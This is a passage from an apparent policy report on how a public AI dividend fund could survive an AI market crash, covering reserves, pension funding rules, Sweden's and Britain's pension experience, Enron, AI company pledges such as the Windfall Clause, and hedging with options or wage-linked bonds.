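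The choice of bonds also matters. In 2022, when American technology shares lost a third of their value, Chile's fund lost about 12 percent in dollars because interest rates rose and the dollar strengthened against the fund's other currencies. Bonds that mature within a few months would have lost much less from the rise in rates. They usually earn a little less, but a government that may need the money at short notice has good reason to accept that.

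### Borrowing instead of saving

A government could skip the reserve, keep all its money in shares and borrow to maintain payouts in a crash. Or it could use the money to pay down debt now and borrow it back later. IMF's *Chile* (2023) advises either cutting debt in this way, to leave room for borrowing, or building up liquid assets. It warns against borrowing at high interest rates to fill the fund.

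For Chile, the two options differ little in cost. In 2026 it has paid about 0.9 percentage points more than the United States on its dollar bonds, based on the IMF's *Request for an Arrangement Under the Flexible Credit Line* (2026). If Chile borrowed $20 billion and put it into similar US bonds, it would lose about $180 million a year, or 0.05 percent of GDP. For this small cost, it would have money to spend if it could not borrow in a crisis.

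For the United States, the two are nearly the same thing. If the government put $700 billion into its own Treasury bonds, it would owe the money to itself, and it would have to borrow from the public to spend the reserve. The main advantage of such a reserve is legal. Congress could give the fund standing permission to spend its bonds, and swapping them for bonds held by the public would not raise the total debt that counts towards the federal debt limit.

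Borrowing works best for countries whose bonds investors want most when they are frightened. In late 2008 the interest rate on ten-year American government bonds fell from about 4 percent to little more than 2 percent, even as the deficit was rising toward almost 10 percent of GDP. A government in that position could borrow $530 per person each year for three years, about $540 billion in total, without much difficulty. At 4 percent, the interest would then be about $22 billion a year, owed only if a crash had led the government to borrow, while holding the reserve instead of shares costs $28 billion every year.

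A government with low debt before a crash can quickly lose its ability to borrow during one, as Ireland did. Its public debt was about a quarter of GDP in 2007. By November 2010, after the state had guaranteed its banks, investors were demanding more than 8 percent interest on its ten-year bonds, and the government had to accept an €85 billion rescue programme. Ireland had to provide €17.5 billion of this itself, partly from its pension reserve.

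In August 2026 the IMF approved a credit line for Chile of about $11.8 billion, three times the size of the country's stabilisation fund. Chile can draw on the credit line at any time for two years without new policy conditions, but it must continue to qualify and must repay whatever it draws. The IMF lists a sudden loss of faith in AI's productivity gains among the risks to Chile. Data centres use a lot of copper, so an AI bust could cut Chile's income just as investors became less willing to lend.

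Chile has less room to borrow than it did in 2009, when its public debt was about 6 percent of GDP. Debt reached 41.5 percent in 2025, and the fiscal council expects it to peak at 48 percent in 2033 if the government takes no further measures. During the pandemic, the government borrowed heavily and also drained the fund.

If investors lost confidence in American government debt during an AI crash, a reserve of Treasury bonds would fail along with the borrowing it was meant to replace. The bonds would lose value, as in Norway's debt-crisis scenario, and the government would need new lenders to turn them into cash. The Federal Reserve could keep the payments going by creating dollars to buy the bonds, but this could push up prices and reduce what each payment bought.

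Short-term foreign government bonds would protect better against that outcome, but they would lose value in a global crisis that strengthened the dollar. Buying $700 billion of them would also take years and could annoy the countries whose currencies it pushed up. A smaller foreign reserve that covered the $530 gap for one year would require about $180 billion, and the United States would have to borrow the rest, if it still could.

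## Pension funds and workers' savings in falling markets

A pension fund promises particular people an income, whereas Chile's stabilisation fund can lose money without breaking a promise to anyone. Regulators check whether the pension fund still has enough assets to pay what it promised. After a crash, these checks can push it to sell shares at low prices, even though it won't need most of the money for decades. A public AI fund that guaranteed every citizen $1,000 a year would be making the same kind of promise.

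### How a long-term investor ends up selling low

A pension fund values its investments at current market prices. It also estimates how much money it would need today to pay all the pensions it owes. Its funding ratio is the value of its investments divided by this estimate.

Suppose a fund owes pensions worth $100 million and has $78 million in shares and $52 million in bonds, for a funding ratio of 130 percent. Its regulator requires a surplus large enough to cover a 25 percent fall in the value of its shares. Such a fall would lose the fund $19.5 million, and its surplus is $30 million, so it meets the requirement.

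Shares then lose 30 percent. The fund's shares are worth $54.6 million and its surplus is $6.6 million, but the rule requires a surplus of $13.7 million. The fund could comply by selling more than half its shares right after the fall, leaving $26.4 million. Alternatively, employers could pay in about $7 million, or the fund could cut pensions by 7 percent. The regulator could also waive the rule and hope for a recovery.

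| Response | Funding ratio if shares recover fully | Funding ratio if shares lose another 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Sell shares and buy bonds | 118% | 99% |
| Employers pay in $7 million | 137% | 97% |
| Cut pensions by 7% | 140% of the lower pensions | 97% of the lower pensions |
| Waive the rule | 130% | 90% |

Selling protects pensioners best if shares keep falling, so the regulator has a good reason for the rule. But if shares recover, the sale has cost the fund $12 million. The fund keeps its shares if employers pay more or pensioners accept smaller payments, but both may be short of money in a recession.

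Falling interest rates can make the shortfall worse because a fund whose investments earn less needs more money today to pay the same pensions later. According to Chief Investment Officer's *Falling Discount Rates Drive Milliman 100’s Largest Funding Decline This Year*, this was the main cause of the largest funding decline of 2026 in an index of large American company plans. If an AI bust led central banks to cut rates, such plans could lose assets and owe more at the same time. American public plans mostly avoid the increase in what they owe because they calculate it using the return they expect to earn, which they rarely change.

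Funds also limit investments that are hard to sell. Suppose a fund has $80 million in listed shares and bonds and $20 million in private companies, and limits private stakes to 25 percent of the total. If the listed part falls by 35 percent, the private stakes make up 28 percent of the fund, even though it has bought no more of them. An investment manager told S&P Global (2025) that many pension funds respond by slowing or pausing new private investments. A fund that needs to get back under its limit quickly may have to sell private stakes at a discount.

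### What funds did in past crashes

In the IMF working paper *Procyclical Behavior of Institutional Investors During the Recent Financial Crisis*, Papaioannou, Park and colleagues (2013) found that major long-term investors invested procyclically during the crisis, selling risky assets as prices fell. They considered this understandable, and perhaps rational, for each institution, though it made the crisis worse for everyone. Macrosynergy's *When long-term institutional investors turn pro-cyclical* lists the causes they suggested, which include underestimating in good times how much cash a fund will need and judging fund managers on short-term results.

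Jukka Pihlman and Han van der Hoorn, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier estimated that central banks' reserve managers pulled around $500 billion out of commercial banks during the crisis. These managers had no pensions to pay, so solvency rules cannot be the whole explanation. Jones, an IMF economist, studied asset owners with a total of $24 trillion and also found that their portfolio changes typically looked procyclical. One remedy he proposes is to manage the risk of a long-term shortfall instead of reacting to short-term price swings.

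In a 2014 discussion paper, the Bank of England and an industry working group found signs that British insurers had sold shares after the dot-com crash, when falling prices threatened their solvency. The evidence on pension funds was more mixed. The regulator had relaxed the insurers' solvency test during the crash to reduce the pressure to sell.

Other studies found that funds bought into falling markets. Leo de Haan and Jan Kakes studied Dutch pension funds and insurers from 1999 to 2005 and found that they tended to buy assets that had fallen and sell those that had risen. Pension funds did this especially in the share crash of 2002–03. Jacob Bikker, Dirk Broeders and Jan de Dreu studied Dutch pension funds from 1999 to 2006 and found the same tendency, but weaker. Each quarter, the funds reversed about 39 percent of the change in their asset mix caused by share prices. If a fall cut shares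 from 50 to 46 percent of a typical fund, it would buy enough to bring them back to about 47.6 percent. But over a longer period, the funds also lowered their targets for shares after poor returns, which is procyclical.

German records of who owned which securities show that banks and investment funds tended to sell securities that had fallen in price, and investment funds did so even more during the crisis. Insurers and pension funds bought them. *Are pension funds a stabilising factor in financial markets*, a working paper published by the International Organisation of Pension Supervisors, found that pension funds in Poland, Chile and Italy increased their average purchases of shares and private bonds during the financial crisis. It also found some evidence of procyclical trading by Chilean funds, mostly in foreign shares.

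These findings conflict less than they seem to, because some investors must buy when others sell. The German results suggest that it matters how easily investors can withdraw their money. An investment fund has to sell assets when its customers withdraw, whereas a pension fund's members usually cannot. A national AI fund would share the pension fund's advantage as long as citizens could not cash in their stakes. Anthropic's proposed accounts would lose some of that advantage, because workers could withdraw money for retraining after losing their jobs.

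### Sweden's automatic balancing

Sweden's public pension system avoids forced sales by cutting pensions. Today's workers pay most of the cost of today's pensions, and buffer funds invest the system's savings. Each year the government calculates a balance ratio:

*R* = (*K* × *L* + *F*)/*D*

*K* is the amount workers and employers contribute in a year, and *L* is the average time between paying money in and receiving it as a pension, about 32 years. *F* is the value of the buffer funds, and *D* is the value of all the pensions the system owes.

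Pensions normally rise each year by the growth in average income minus 1.6 percent. If *R* falls below 1, the system also multiplies them by *R*. When *R* rises above 1 again, pensions grow faster than usual until they return to their old path. Pensioners never get back what they lost in the meantime.

The buffer funds lost about 22 percent in 2008. At the end of that year they held 707 billion kronor, and the system's future contributions were valued at 6,477 billion. The system owed 7,428 billion, so its ratio of assets to liabilities was 0.967. The buffer funds made up only a tenth of the system's assets, but the ratio had been just 1.003 a year earlier, so there was almost no margin for a loss.

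Under the original rule, pensions would have fallen by about 4.5 percent in 2010, an election year. In 2009 parliament decided to use the buffer funds' average value over three years instead. This raised the ratio to 0.983 and reduced the cut to 3 percent. Sweden later dropped the averaging and now applies only a third of any shortfall each year. The table shows how pensions would have changed under each rule in 2010, when average income grew by 0.3 percent.

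| Rule | Ratio applied | Change in pensions in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | – | −1.3% |
| Original rule | 0.967 | −4.5% |
| Three-year average | 0.983 | −3.0% |
| A third of the shortfall | 0.989 | −2.4% |

In 2011 pensions fell by another 4.3 percent. Someone who had received 10,000 kronor a month in 2009 now got about 9,280. The government softened the loss by cutting pensioners' taxes, and a separate guarantee protected people with very low pensions.

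Averaging did not help with the second cut. The buffer funds had earned almost 20 percent in 2009, but the average still included their low value from 2008. Using the average gave a ratio of 0.955, while using their current value would have given 0.957. By then the main problem was that fewer people were working, which lowered contributions.

Sweden's pension system passed part of the losses on to pensioners, but its buffer funds did not have to sell shares to restore the ratio, so they gained from the recovery. The timing could also have been worse, because the losses of 2008 reached pensioners in 2010, when the economy was growing strongly again, though unemployment was still above 8 percent.

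If AI displaced enough workers to cut contributions by 10 percent, the system's assets under this formula would fall by about 650 billion kronor, based on 2008 figures. The buffer funds would have to almost double in value to make up for the loss. They might do so in an AI boom if they owned enough AI shares, but in an investment bust contributions and the buffer funds would both shrink, as they did after 2008.

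### Britain's hedge and its cash calls

British pension schemes discovered in September 2022 that they could run short of cash while their finances were improving. They had mainly worried about falling interest rates, which make future pensions more expensive, so many had bought long-term British government bonds, known as gilts, which gain value when rates fall. To buy enough gilts and still have money for shares, they borrowed through liability-driven investment funds.

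Suppose a scheme owes pensions worth £100 million. It has £55 million in shares and other assets, and it puts another £25 million into a fund that borrows £50 million and buys £75 million of gilts. Interest rates then rise by about one percentage point, and both the gilts and the pensions the scheme owes lose 20 percent of their value.

The scheme now owes only £80 million. Its gilts are worth £60 million, or £10 million after subtracting the debt, which brings its total assets to £65 million when its other investments are included. Its deficit has shrunk from £20 million to £15 million. But the gilt fund now holds six pounds of gilts for every pound of its own money, up from three at the start, and its lenders want more security. To get back to three, the scheme has to find £10 million in cash within days, or the fund has to sell £30 million of gilts.

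This happened to many schemes at once after the British government announced large unfunded tax cuts on 23 September. The interest rate on 30-year gilts rose from under 4 percent to around 5 percent within four trading days. Funds sold gilts to raise cash, which pushed prices down further and led to more demands for cash. Bank of England researchers later estimated that the forced sales caused at least half of the fall in gilt prices.

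On 28 September the Bank of England offered to buy long-term gilts, and it spent £19.3 billion by the middle of October. This gave the schemes time to raise cash, but those that had already sold gilts could face a lasting loss. If the scheme in the example sold £30 million of gilts and rates then returned to their starting level, its deficit would be £27.5 million instead of the original £20 million. The Bank has since recommended that these funds hold enough spare money to survive a rate rise of at least 2.5 percentage points.

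A public AI fund could run into this problem if it hedged with contracts that gain when AI shares fall. Suppose a fund with $1 trillion of AI shares bet against $500 billion of them. If AI shares rose by 40 percent, the fund would gain $200 billion overall, but it would owe $200 billion in cash on the contracts. If the Sanders fund couldn't sell shares, it might be unable to pay.

### Enron: wages and savings in one company

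At the American energy company Enron, about 62 percent of the money in the workers' retirement plan was in Enron shares at the end of 2000. Many employees had chosen to buy them. Enron also matched part of employees' savings with its own shares, which employees generally could not sell before age 50.

Enron's shares peaked at about $90 in August 2000 and were worth less than $1 when the company filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. For about two weeks that autumn, while the price was still falling, employees could not trade in their retirement accounts because the plan was changing administrators. Around 4,000 people lost their jobs almost immediately after the bankruptcy filing.

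An Enron worker with a $60,000 salary and $200,000 in the plan, invested like the average account, would have held $124,000 in Enron shares. The collapse would have wiped out nearly all of that money just as the salary stopped. With 10 percent in Enron shares, the worker would have lost about $20,000. Under the portfolio rule for wage earners, this worker should have owned few or no Enron shares.

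In 1974, Congress had barred traditional pension funds from putting more than 10 percent of their assets in the employer's shares, but the limit did not cover most plans like Enron's. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires 30 days' notice before most trading freezes and, during a freeze, bars executives from trading company shares they received through their jobs. The Pension Protection Act of 2006 lets workers at listed companies sell employer shares at any time if they bought them with their own contributions, and after three years of service if the employer contributed them. Neither law caps how much employer stock workers may hold. Even so, employer shares fell from 19 percent of the money in plans like Enron's in 1999 to around 5 percent two decades later.

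These rules protect workers from their own employer's failure, but do little to protect them from a crash in an industry on which the whole economy depends. By the end of 2025, the ten largest companies made up more than 40 percent of the S&P 500, according to Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* (2026). A worker with $100,000 in a fund that tracks this index has more than $40,000 in those ten companies, most of them technology giants. Palladino (2026) points out in *Your Retirement Savings Are Fueling the AI Bubble* that Americans are financing data centres through their retirement accounts even though most oppose the build-out. An electrician who wires those data centres and saves in such a fund could lose work and part of their savings in the same crash, a milder version of what happened to Enron's employees.

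### What public pension funds own in AI

American state and local pension funds already give the public a large indirect stake in AI. John reported in *'There is no escaping'* (2026) that they held $578 billion to $707 billion in AI-related companies at the end of June 2026, or 9 to 11 percent of their assets. That is more than 13 times the value of the stake OpenAI reportedly offered the government.

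The Equable Institute, a pension research group, based the estimate on the 25 largest funds' share filings. The result depends heavily on what counts as an AI company. Seven technology giants, including Apple and Tesla, account for 63 percent of the total, according to Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*, and some of them earn most of their money from products other than AI. But the figure does not fully count stakes in private companies or loans to AI companies. Benham and MacLellan's *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question* adds that property and infrastructure investments can also depend on AI.

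The table shows some of the most exposed and largest funds. The last column assumes that their AI holdings fall by 53 percent, as all shares do in Norway's stress test, and that their other holdings do not fall.

| Pension fund | AI holdings | Share of assets | Loss on the whole fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado PERA | $14.3 billion | 18.7% | 9.9% |
| Minnesota SBI | $18.6 billion | 17.4% | 9.2% |
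| New York City funds | $42.5 billion | 14.8% | 7.8% |
| CalSTRS (California teachers) | $46.2 billion | 11.0% | 5.8% |
| CalPERS (California public employees) | $65.2 billion | 10.4% | 5.5% |

Few of these funds set out to bet on AI, but they mostly track share indices, so their AI holdings grew as AI companies' share prices rose. Randazzo, who runs the Equable Institute, reports in *The Many Ways A.I. Will Reshape Pensions* that staff at the Los Angeles County employees' fund found this year that between 8 and 19 percent of its $94 billion depended on AI. Royal (2026), in *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?*, quotes Randazzo as saying that some plans lack good regular reporting on where they hold shares.

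Some pension funds invested in AI companies deliberately. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan joined a 2025 funding round that valued Anthropic at $183 billion, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). North Carolina also owned a stake when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 (WWAY, *North Carolina's Anthropic investment could benefit state workers, retirees*, 2026). Hornstein notes in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that big public plans stand to gain from AI well before any sovereign wealth fund exists. But a retired teacher with a fixed pension usually doesn't get a bigger cheque when Anthropic's shares rise. Much of the gain goes to taxpayers, whose required contributions fall.

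These funds faced a small test in the autumn of 2026, when Nvidia's shares fell 47.5 percent between 6 October and 20 November, partly because its chief executive, Jensen Huang, abruptly resigned. The shares jumped 31 percent in a day when the board reinstated him, but ended November about 36 percent below their peak. CalPERS had cut its Nvidia holding from 76.4 million shares to 46.1 million in the first half of the year. If it kept the rest throughout the fall, its stake lost about $5.2 billion from peak to trough. It would have lost $8.7 billion if it had sold nothing.

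CalPERS cut its direct holdings in all seven technology giants by 26 percent over the same six months, according to 金融界's *美国最大公务员退休基金减持科技巨头 总仓位下降26%* (2026). Its deputy investment chief said it was spreading the money over hundreds of companies. Selling is much easier in a boom than in a crash, but CalPERS has also been putting more into private equity, which is hard to sell if the fund needs cash.

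As in Norway, a general fall in shares would hurt public pension plans far more than a fall in AI companies alone. In mid-2026 the plans had an average funding ratio of 85 percent and a total shortfall of $1.13 trillion. If only their AI holdings lost 53 percent, the ratio would fall to about 80 percent. If their whole portfolio lost 21.5 percent, as an even mix of shares and bonds does in Norway's AI scenario, the ratio would fall to about 67 percent and the shortfall would grow to $2.5 trillion. Randazzo told John that at this level of concentration "there is no escaping the ebbs and flows of the market".

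The funds would also fall together. Equable Institute's *Executive directors report the same bet a thousand times* argues that public plans have ended up taking the same risks even where their strategies differ. The gap in yearly returns between funds at the 75th and 25th percentiles averaged 8.6 percentage points in the decade to 2016, and half that over the following decade.

American public pension plans have no national solvency rule that would make them all sell at once. They can keep their shares, and even buy more as Norway does, but state and local governments then have to cover the shortfall. These governments already pay pension funds almost 32 cents for every dollar of wages, and 22 of those cents go towards past shortfalls. Paying off another $1.38 trillion over 20 years at 6.9 percent interest would cost about $129 billion a year, or $380 per American. Most plans phase in losses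 over several years, and a recovery in share prices would reduce what governments owe.

Governments could still have to pay more into pension funds when they are least able to. Lipton (2026), in *Look beyond funded ratios for hidden pension risks*, warns that investments that fall together may force governments to contribute more in the next downturn. California is especially exposed because its two big pension funds hold about $111 billion of AI shares. In a crash, the state would owe the funds more just as its tax revenue fell, and public workers could face both layoffs and higher pension contributions.

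## Insurance, guarantees and claims tied to wages or output

Pension funds and governments can try to buy protection against a crash, but the seller may fail in the same crash. The insurance group AIG and several smaller bond insurers had sold protection against losses on American mortgages, and those losses ruined them in 2008. A pledge by AI companies to support the public in a slump could fail in the same way.

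### Insurers caught in the losses they insured

A small unit of AIG sold credit default swaps, contracts that compensate the buyer if a borrower fails to pay. At the end of 2007 it was protecting about $527 billion of debt, including $78 billion of securities built largely from mortgages. Buyers could demand cash collateral if the securities lost value or rating agencies downgraded AIG, and both happened in 2008. AIG had also bought mortgage securities, so its own assets were shrinking when it needed the cash. On 16 September, the day after a downgrade, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

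AIG's customers got their money because the government rescued the company. Customers of the bond insurers often did worse. These insurers began by covering the bonds of American towns and states, which rarely default, then moved into mortgage securities. In July 2008 one of them, XL Capital Assurance, paid the bank Merrill Lynch $500 million to cancel contracts insuring $3.7 billion of these securities. Merrill sold similar ones that month for 22 cents on the dollar. If the insured securities had lost as much, Merrill recovered only about 17 cents per dollar of insured loss.

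### When default and exposure rise together

The usual formula for the expected loss on a promise is

*L* = *p* × *A* × *s*

Here *p* is the probability that the payer defaults, *A* is the exposure, or the amount the payer owes, and *s* is the share of that amount the creditor loses. Suppose an AI company guarantees part of the payments from a public fund. The company owes little in normal years and a lot in a bust. The record since 2000 suggests that the chance of a bust is 8 percent a year.

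| Kind of year | Chance | Company owes | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 92% | $2 billion | 1% |
| AI investment bust | 8% | $12 billion | 30% |
| Average | – | $2.8 billion | 3.3% |

If the public loses 60 percent of what a defaulting company owes, putting the averages into the formula gives an expected loss of $56 million a year. Working out each kind of year separately gives $184 million, more than three times as much. Using averages understates the loss because the company is most likely to default when it owes $12 billion. The share lost may rise too, because a failed company's chips and data centres would fetch little in a bust. If the public lost 90 percent in a bust, the expected loss would be $270 million a year.

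Banks face this problem when they calculate how much to subtract from the value of a contract because the other side might default. Hull and White (2012), in *CVA and Wrong-Way Risk*, proposed linking the two risks directly. In its simplest form, their model is

*h* = exp(*a* + *bw*)

Here *h* is the rate at which the payer defaults, *w* is the value of what it owes, and *a* sets the general level of default. The contract has wrong-way risk if *b* is positive, because the default rate then rises with the amount owed, whereas the two are unrelated if *b* is zero. In the example, *b* is about 0.36 per billion dollars, so every extra billion the company owes raises its default rate by about 43 percent.

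Including a positive link between default and exposure doesn't guarantee a cautious estimate. The link always raises the expected loss in a single year, but Ghamami and Goldberg (2014) showed in *Stochastic Intensity Models of Wrong Way Risk* that, over several years, models of this kind can produce an expected loss no higher than if default and exposure were unrelated. The result depends on how the bank fits the model to market data.

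International bank rules add rougher safety margins. One multiplies a bank's modelled exposure by 1.4, partly to allow for wrong-way risk, which would raise the $56 million in the example only to $78 million. The Basel III rules, which regulators agreed after the 2008 crisis, also require banks to fit their exposure models to a period of market stress. Pykhtin (2012), in *General wrong-way risk and stress calibration of exposure*, argues that this doesn't properly account for wrong-way risk and can severely overstate exposure, even in a crisis.

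A stricter rule applies when a contract's payer is legally connected to the company whose shares or debt the contract depends on. The bank must then value the contract as if that company had already defaulted. A government could test AI pledges similarly, by counting only what each company could pay if AI shares had already crashed.

### What company pledges would pay

The best-developed pledge is the Windfall Clause, a proposal for AI companies to sign a binding promise to donate part of any extremely large profits. The full report by O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, says it is meant for "a narrow set of low-probability future scenarios". An earlier paper by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), also called *The Windfall Clause*, proposed a scale that works like income tax brackets:

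| Company's yearly profit as a share of world output | Donation from profit within this bracket |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output is $120 trillion, a company owes nothing on its first $120 billion of yearly profit. A company with $2 trillion in profit would owe about $171 billion. The money is meant to benefit humanity, and splitting that $171 billion equally would give each person in the world about $21.

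The amount also depends on how many companies share the profits. If five companies earned $400 billion each, they would earn the same $2 trillion in total but owe only $14 billion between them. The clause therefore pays well only if one or two companies dominate. It would pay nothing in a bust, or if AI displaced workers without making AI companies profitable.

A commenter on *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms* pointed out that the clause effectively ranks below all of a company's other debts, since a bankrupt company has no windfall to share. Signing costs a company little in expectation because the donation is so unlikely. The 2020 report argues that this low expected cost also makes the clause legal, since American directors have to act in their company's interest. As insurance for workers, the clause pays out only in the most extreme form of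 the boom.

Even then, a company might refuse to pay. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, examines how English courts would treat a breach. A judge might dismiss a future windfall as "remote speculation" and award little. If a company owed $171 billion and had a 40 percent chance of being made to pay in full, breaking the promise would cost it about $69 billion on average, including $1 billion in legal fees. The company could also sell its technology to a buyer that never signed the clause.

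The law student suggests promising shares instead of money, because English courts are more willing to enforce the delivery of something unique. That would make the pledge more reliable in a boom but not in a bust, when the company could deliver every share it owed and the public would still have little.

| Pledge | AI boom with displacement | AI investment bust | Displacement without AI profits |
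|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Pays if a few companies earn enormous profits | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Guarantee of a fixed payment | Company can easily pay | Company owes most when it is weakest | Company may be unable to pay |
| Shares delivered later | Shares are valuable | Shares are worth little | Shares are worth little |
| Cash now, kept in safe bonds | Pays, but does not grow with AI | Pays | Pays unless inflation is high |

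Collateral, meaning assets that the creditor can keep if the payer defaults, would make a guarantee safer. In the earlier example, $6 billion of safe bonds would cut the public's expected loss from $184 million to $86 million. If the company instead put up $6 billion of AI shares and they fell 53 percent in the bust, the expected loss would still be $132 million.

An AI company that promises to pay citizens has to provide the collateral before a crash. AIG's contracts let customers demand more collateral as its finances worsened, which protected the customers but drained the company's cash. An AI company with similar contracts would have the same problem in a bust, and citizens' demands for collateral might cause it to fail.

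An early transfer of cash removes the risk that the company will default. A boom is a good time for the transfer, because the company can raise the money by selling a few highly priced shares. A transfer made while the company is solvent is also legally safer, since American bankruptcy law often lets a failed company's creditors recover gifts it made while insolvent in the two years before bankruptcy. But guaranteeing every American $1,000 for a single year would take $342 billion, and no AI company is likely to hand over that much in advance.

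### Three ways to hedge an AI fund

A public fund could instead protect itself, most simply by holding government bonds. These gained in Norway's AI correction test, which assumed falling interest rates, but they cost the fund about 4 percentage points a year in lost returns.

South Korea's recent crash shows why a fund can't rely on falling interest rates. *Korea's $8.1 bil. market stabilization fund may fall short of stemming rout* (Lee, 2026) reported that the KOSPI, the country's main share index, had fallen 47.63 percent from its June record by 27 November 2026. The fall was part of a worldwide loss of confidence in AI and chip shares. *South Korea’s stock market stabilization fund exposes risks of chip-led growth* (Korea Pro, 2026) reported that investors were also expecting higher interest rates. Long-term bonds would be a poor hedge in those conditions.

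A put option gives its owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price for a limited time, so it pays when the market price falls below that price. Suppose a fund owns $100 of AI shares and buys the right to sell them for $80 within a year. If the shares fall 53 percent to $47, the option is worth $33 and the fund has $80, less what it paid for the option.

The price depends heavily on how much investors expect shares to move. With an interest rate of 4 percent, the standard option-pricing formula gives a price of about $1.60 if the yearly standard deviation of returns is 25 percent, and $5.30 if it is 40 percent. Actual prices for protection against deep falls are usually higher than the formula's results.

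The test for a safe reserve in the section on Chile also applies to options. Assuming an 8 percent yearly chance of a 53 percent crash, and ignoring smaller falls, the $5.30 option is worth buying if a dollar during the crash is worth at least 2.2 times as much as a dollar in normal times. At $1.60, the option would be a bargain even if a dollar were worth no more than usual during the crash. A fund should therefore buy protection while markets are calm, even though managers will find it hardest to justify then.

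Protecting the $7 trillion of shares in the fund Sanders proposes would cost $371 billion a year at $5.30 per $100, more than the fund's planned annual payout of $350 billion. After a 53 percent crash, the sellers of this protection would owe $2.3 trillion. They would probably be banks and investment funds, many of which would be in trouble at the time. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers on exchanges and collect collateral from both, reduce the risk that sellers fail to pay, but contracts of this size could threaten even a clearing house.

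The third possibility is to own assets that gain value when AI disappoints, such as shares in the call centres Schrager suggested. Suppose these shares would rise 30 percent if investors stopped expecting AI to replace call centres, but the recession after an AI bust would cut share prices by 35 percent. The shares would still lose about 15 percent overall, though that is far better than losing 53 percent.

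| Hedge | Approximate yearly cost per $100 | Result in a bust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds in place of shares | $4 | Gain if interest rates fall | Inflation or a government debt crisis |
| Options to sell at 20% below today's price | $1.60 to $5.30 | Pay $33 after a 53% fall | Sellers may default, and owners may stop buying |
| Shares in companies that AI threatens | Hard to estimate | Probably fall less than AI shares | Lose value when AI displaces workers |

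Call-centre shares are also weak insurance for people. If AI replaced call-centre workers, the shares would collapse just as the workers lost their jobs, whether or not AI companies made a profit. The shares would hedge the fund but add to the risk its owners already face.

### Why CalPERS gave up its crash protection

CalPERS, the Californian pension fund, hired two firms to run option-based hedges against a crash. It gave notice to one, Universa, in October 2019 and had exited that hedge by January 2020. Share prices collapsed a few weeks later in the pandemic. Universa's hedge would have paid more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Calpers Missed a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* (2020). CalPERS kept the second hedge, run by LongTail Alpha, until 31 March and made several hundred million dollars from it.

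Several staff members had argued for keeping both. But the fund had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on them during a long boom, and its new investment chief, Ben Meng, wanted fewer outside managers. Financial Advisor's *CalPERS Forfeited a $1 Billion Payday by Scrapping Market Hedge* quotes an analyst as saying that managers usually balk at investments that lose money most of the time. Meng's predecessor had planned to double the programme, so the protection depended partly on who was in charge.

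Meng had a reasonable case. The Universa hedge covered at most $5 billion of the fund's $200 billion in listed shares. Institutional Investor's *The Inside Story of CalPERS Untimely Tail Hedge Unwind* put the cost at about 0.05 percent. If that refers to the whole fund, which held about $400 billion, it comes to $200 million a year. Covering all the shares at that rate would have cost $8 billion a year, or 4 percent of their value, which is roughly the extra return investors hope to earn from shares.

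Meng said that CalPERS had better alternatives that offset $11 billion of losses during the sell-off (Bloomberg's *Calpers CIO Says His Hedges Worked Better Than Taleb’s*). They included long-term government bonds, which rose as central banks cut interest rates. Universa rejects the claim that its hedge cost too much (Institutional Investor's *CalPERS CIO Called Out By Ex Head of Tail Risk Program*). The $11 billion doesn't settle the argument, because CalPERS had far more money in the alternatives than in options. The same bonds would have lost heavily in 2022, when rates rose.

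A public AI fund would come under more pressure to drop its hedges. If it spent $5 per $100 on options for ten years without a crash, each citizen could see roughly how much larger the yearly payment might have been. A law requiring the fund to spend a small, fixed amount on protection every year would make the hedge harder to cancel, but would also force the fund to buy protection when it was expensive.

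### Claims on national income

All these hedges are tied to share prices, but most households live on wages. In his 1993 book *Macro Markets*, the economist Robert Shiller proposed letting people trade claims on the income of whole countries. Each claim would pay its owner a fixed fraction of a country's income every year, forever. An American household could sell $10,000 of claims on American income and buy $10,000 of claims on the rest of the world's income. If American income then fell 5 percent while income elsewhere stayed the same, and the claims' prices moved in proportion to income, the household would gain about $500.

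Shiller also suggested contracts based on the average income of an occupation. A copywriter could use one to insure against a fall in copywriters' pay without proving why a client left.

Large markets of this kind have never developed. Futures on American house prices, which Shiller helped to create, began trading in Chicago in 2006, just before the housing crash. They could have protected banks and homeowners, but few people used them.

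A claim on GDP would be much steadier than one on AI shares. Inflation-adjusted American output fell about 4 percent in the 2007–09 recession, so a $1,000 payment tied to it would have dropped to about $960. In an AI boom that raised GDP by half, the payment would rise to $1,500. Dividends from AI shares would grow more in that case, rising 3.2-fold in Chen's model. The government would also have to raise $342 billion a year in taxes to fund the GDP-linked payments.

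A claim tied to GDP also misses the main problem in a boom that displaces workers, because output grows while wages shrink. Wages would be a better measure. Uruguay has issued bonds linked to average wages since 2018, mainly for insurers that owe wage-linked pensions.

A government could use wage-linked bonds to free up money in a slump. Suppose it borrows $1 trillion at 5 percent interest, with the rate dropping to 1 percent if total wages fall 5 percent below their trend. In such a slump, it would save $40 billion a year, enough to pay $8,000 each to 5 million unemployed people. Investors would want extra interest in normal years. If they asked for half a percentage point, it would cost $5 billion a year. Investors could not default as an insurer might, because the government would already have their money.

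### Argentina and Ukraine

Argentina and Ukraine issued GDP warrants, securities that pay investors extra if the country's economy grows quickly. Both countries offered the warrants to persuade creditors to accept losses on other debt.

Argentina issued its warrants in 2005. Investors at first considered them almost worthless, but the economy boomed and the government ended up paying about $10 billion. As intended, it owed nothing for 2009, when growth stalled. In 2014 Argentina changed how it measured GDP, and by the new measure, growth in 2013 was just too low to trigger a payment. Investors sued in London, and in 2023 the High Court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion.

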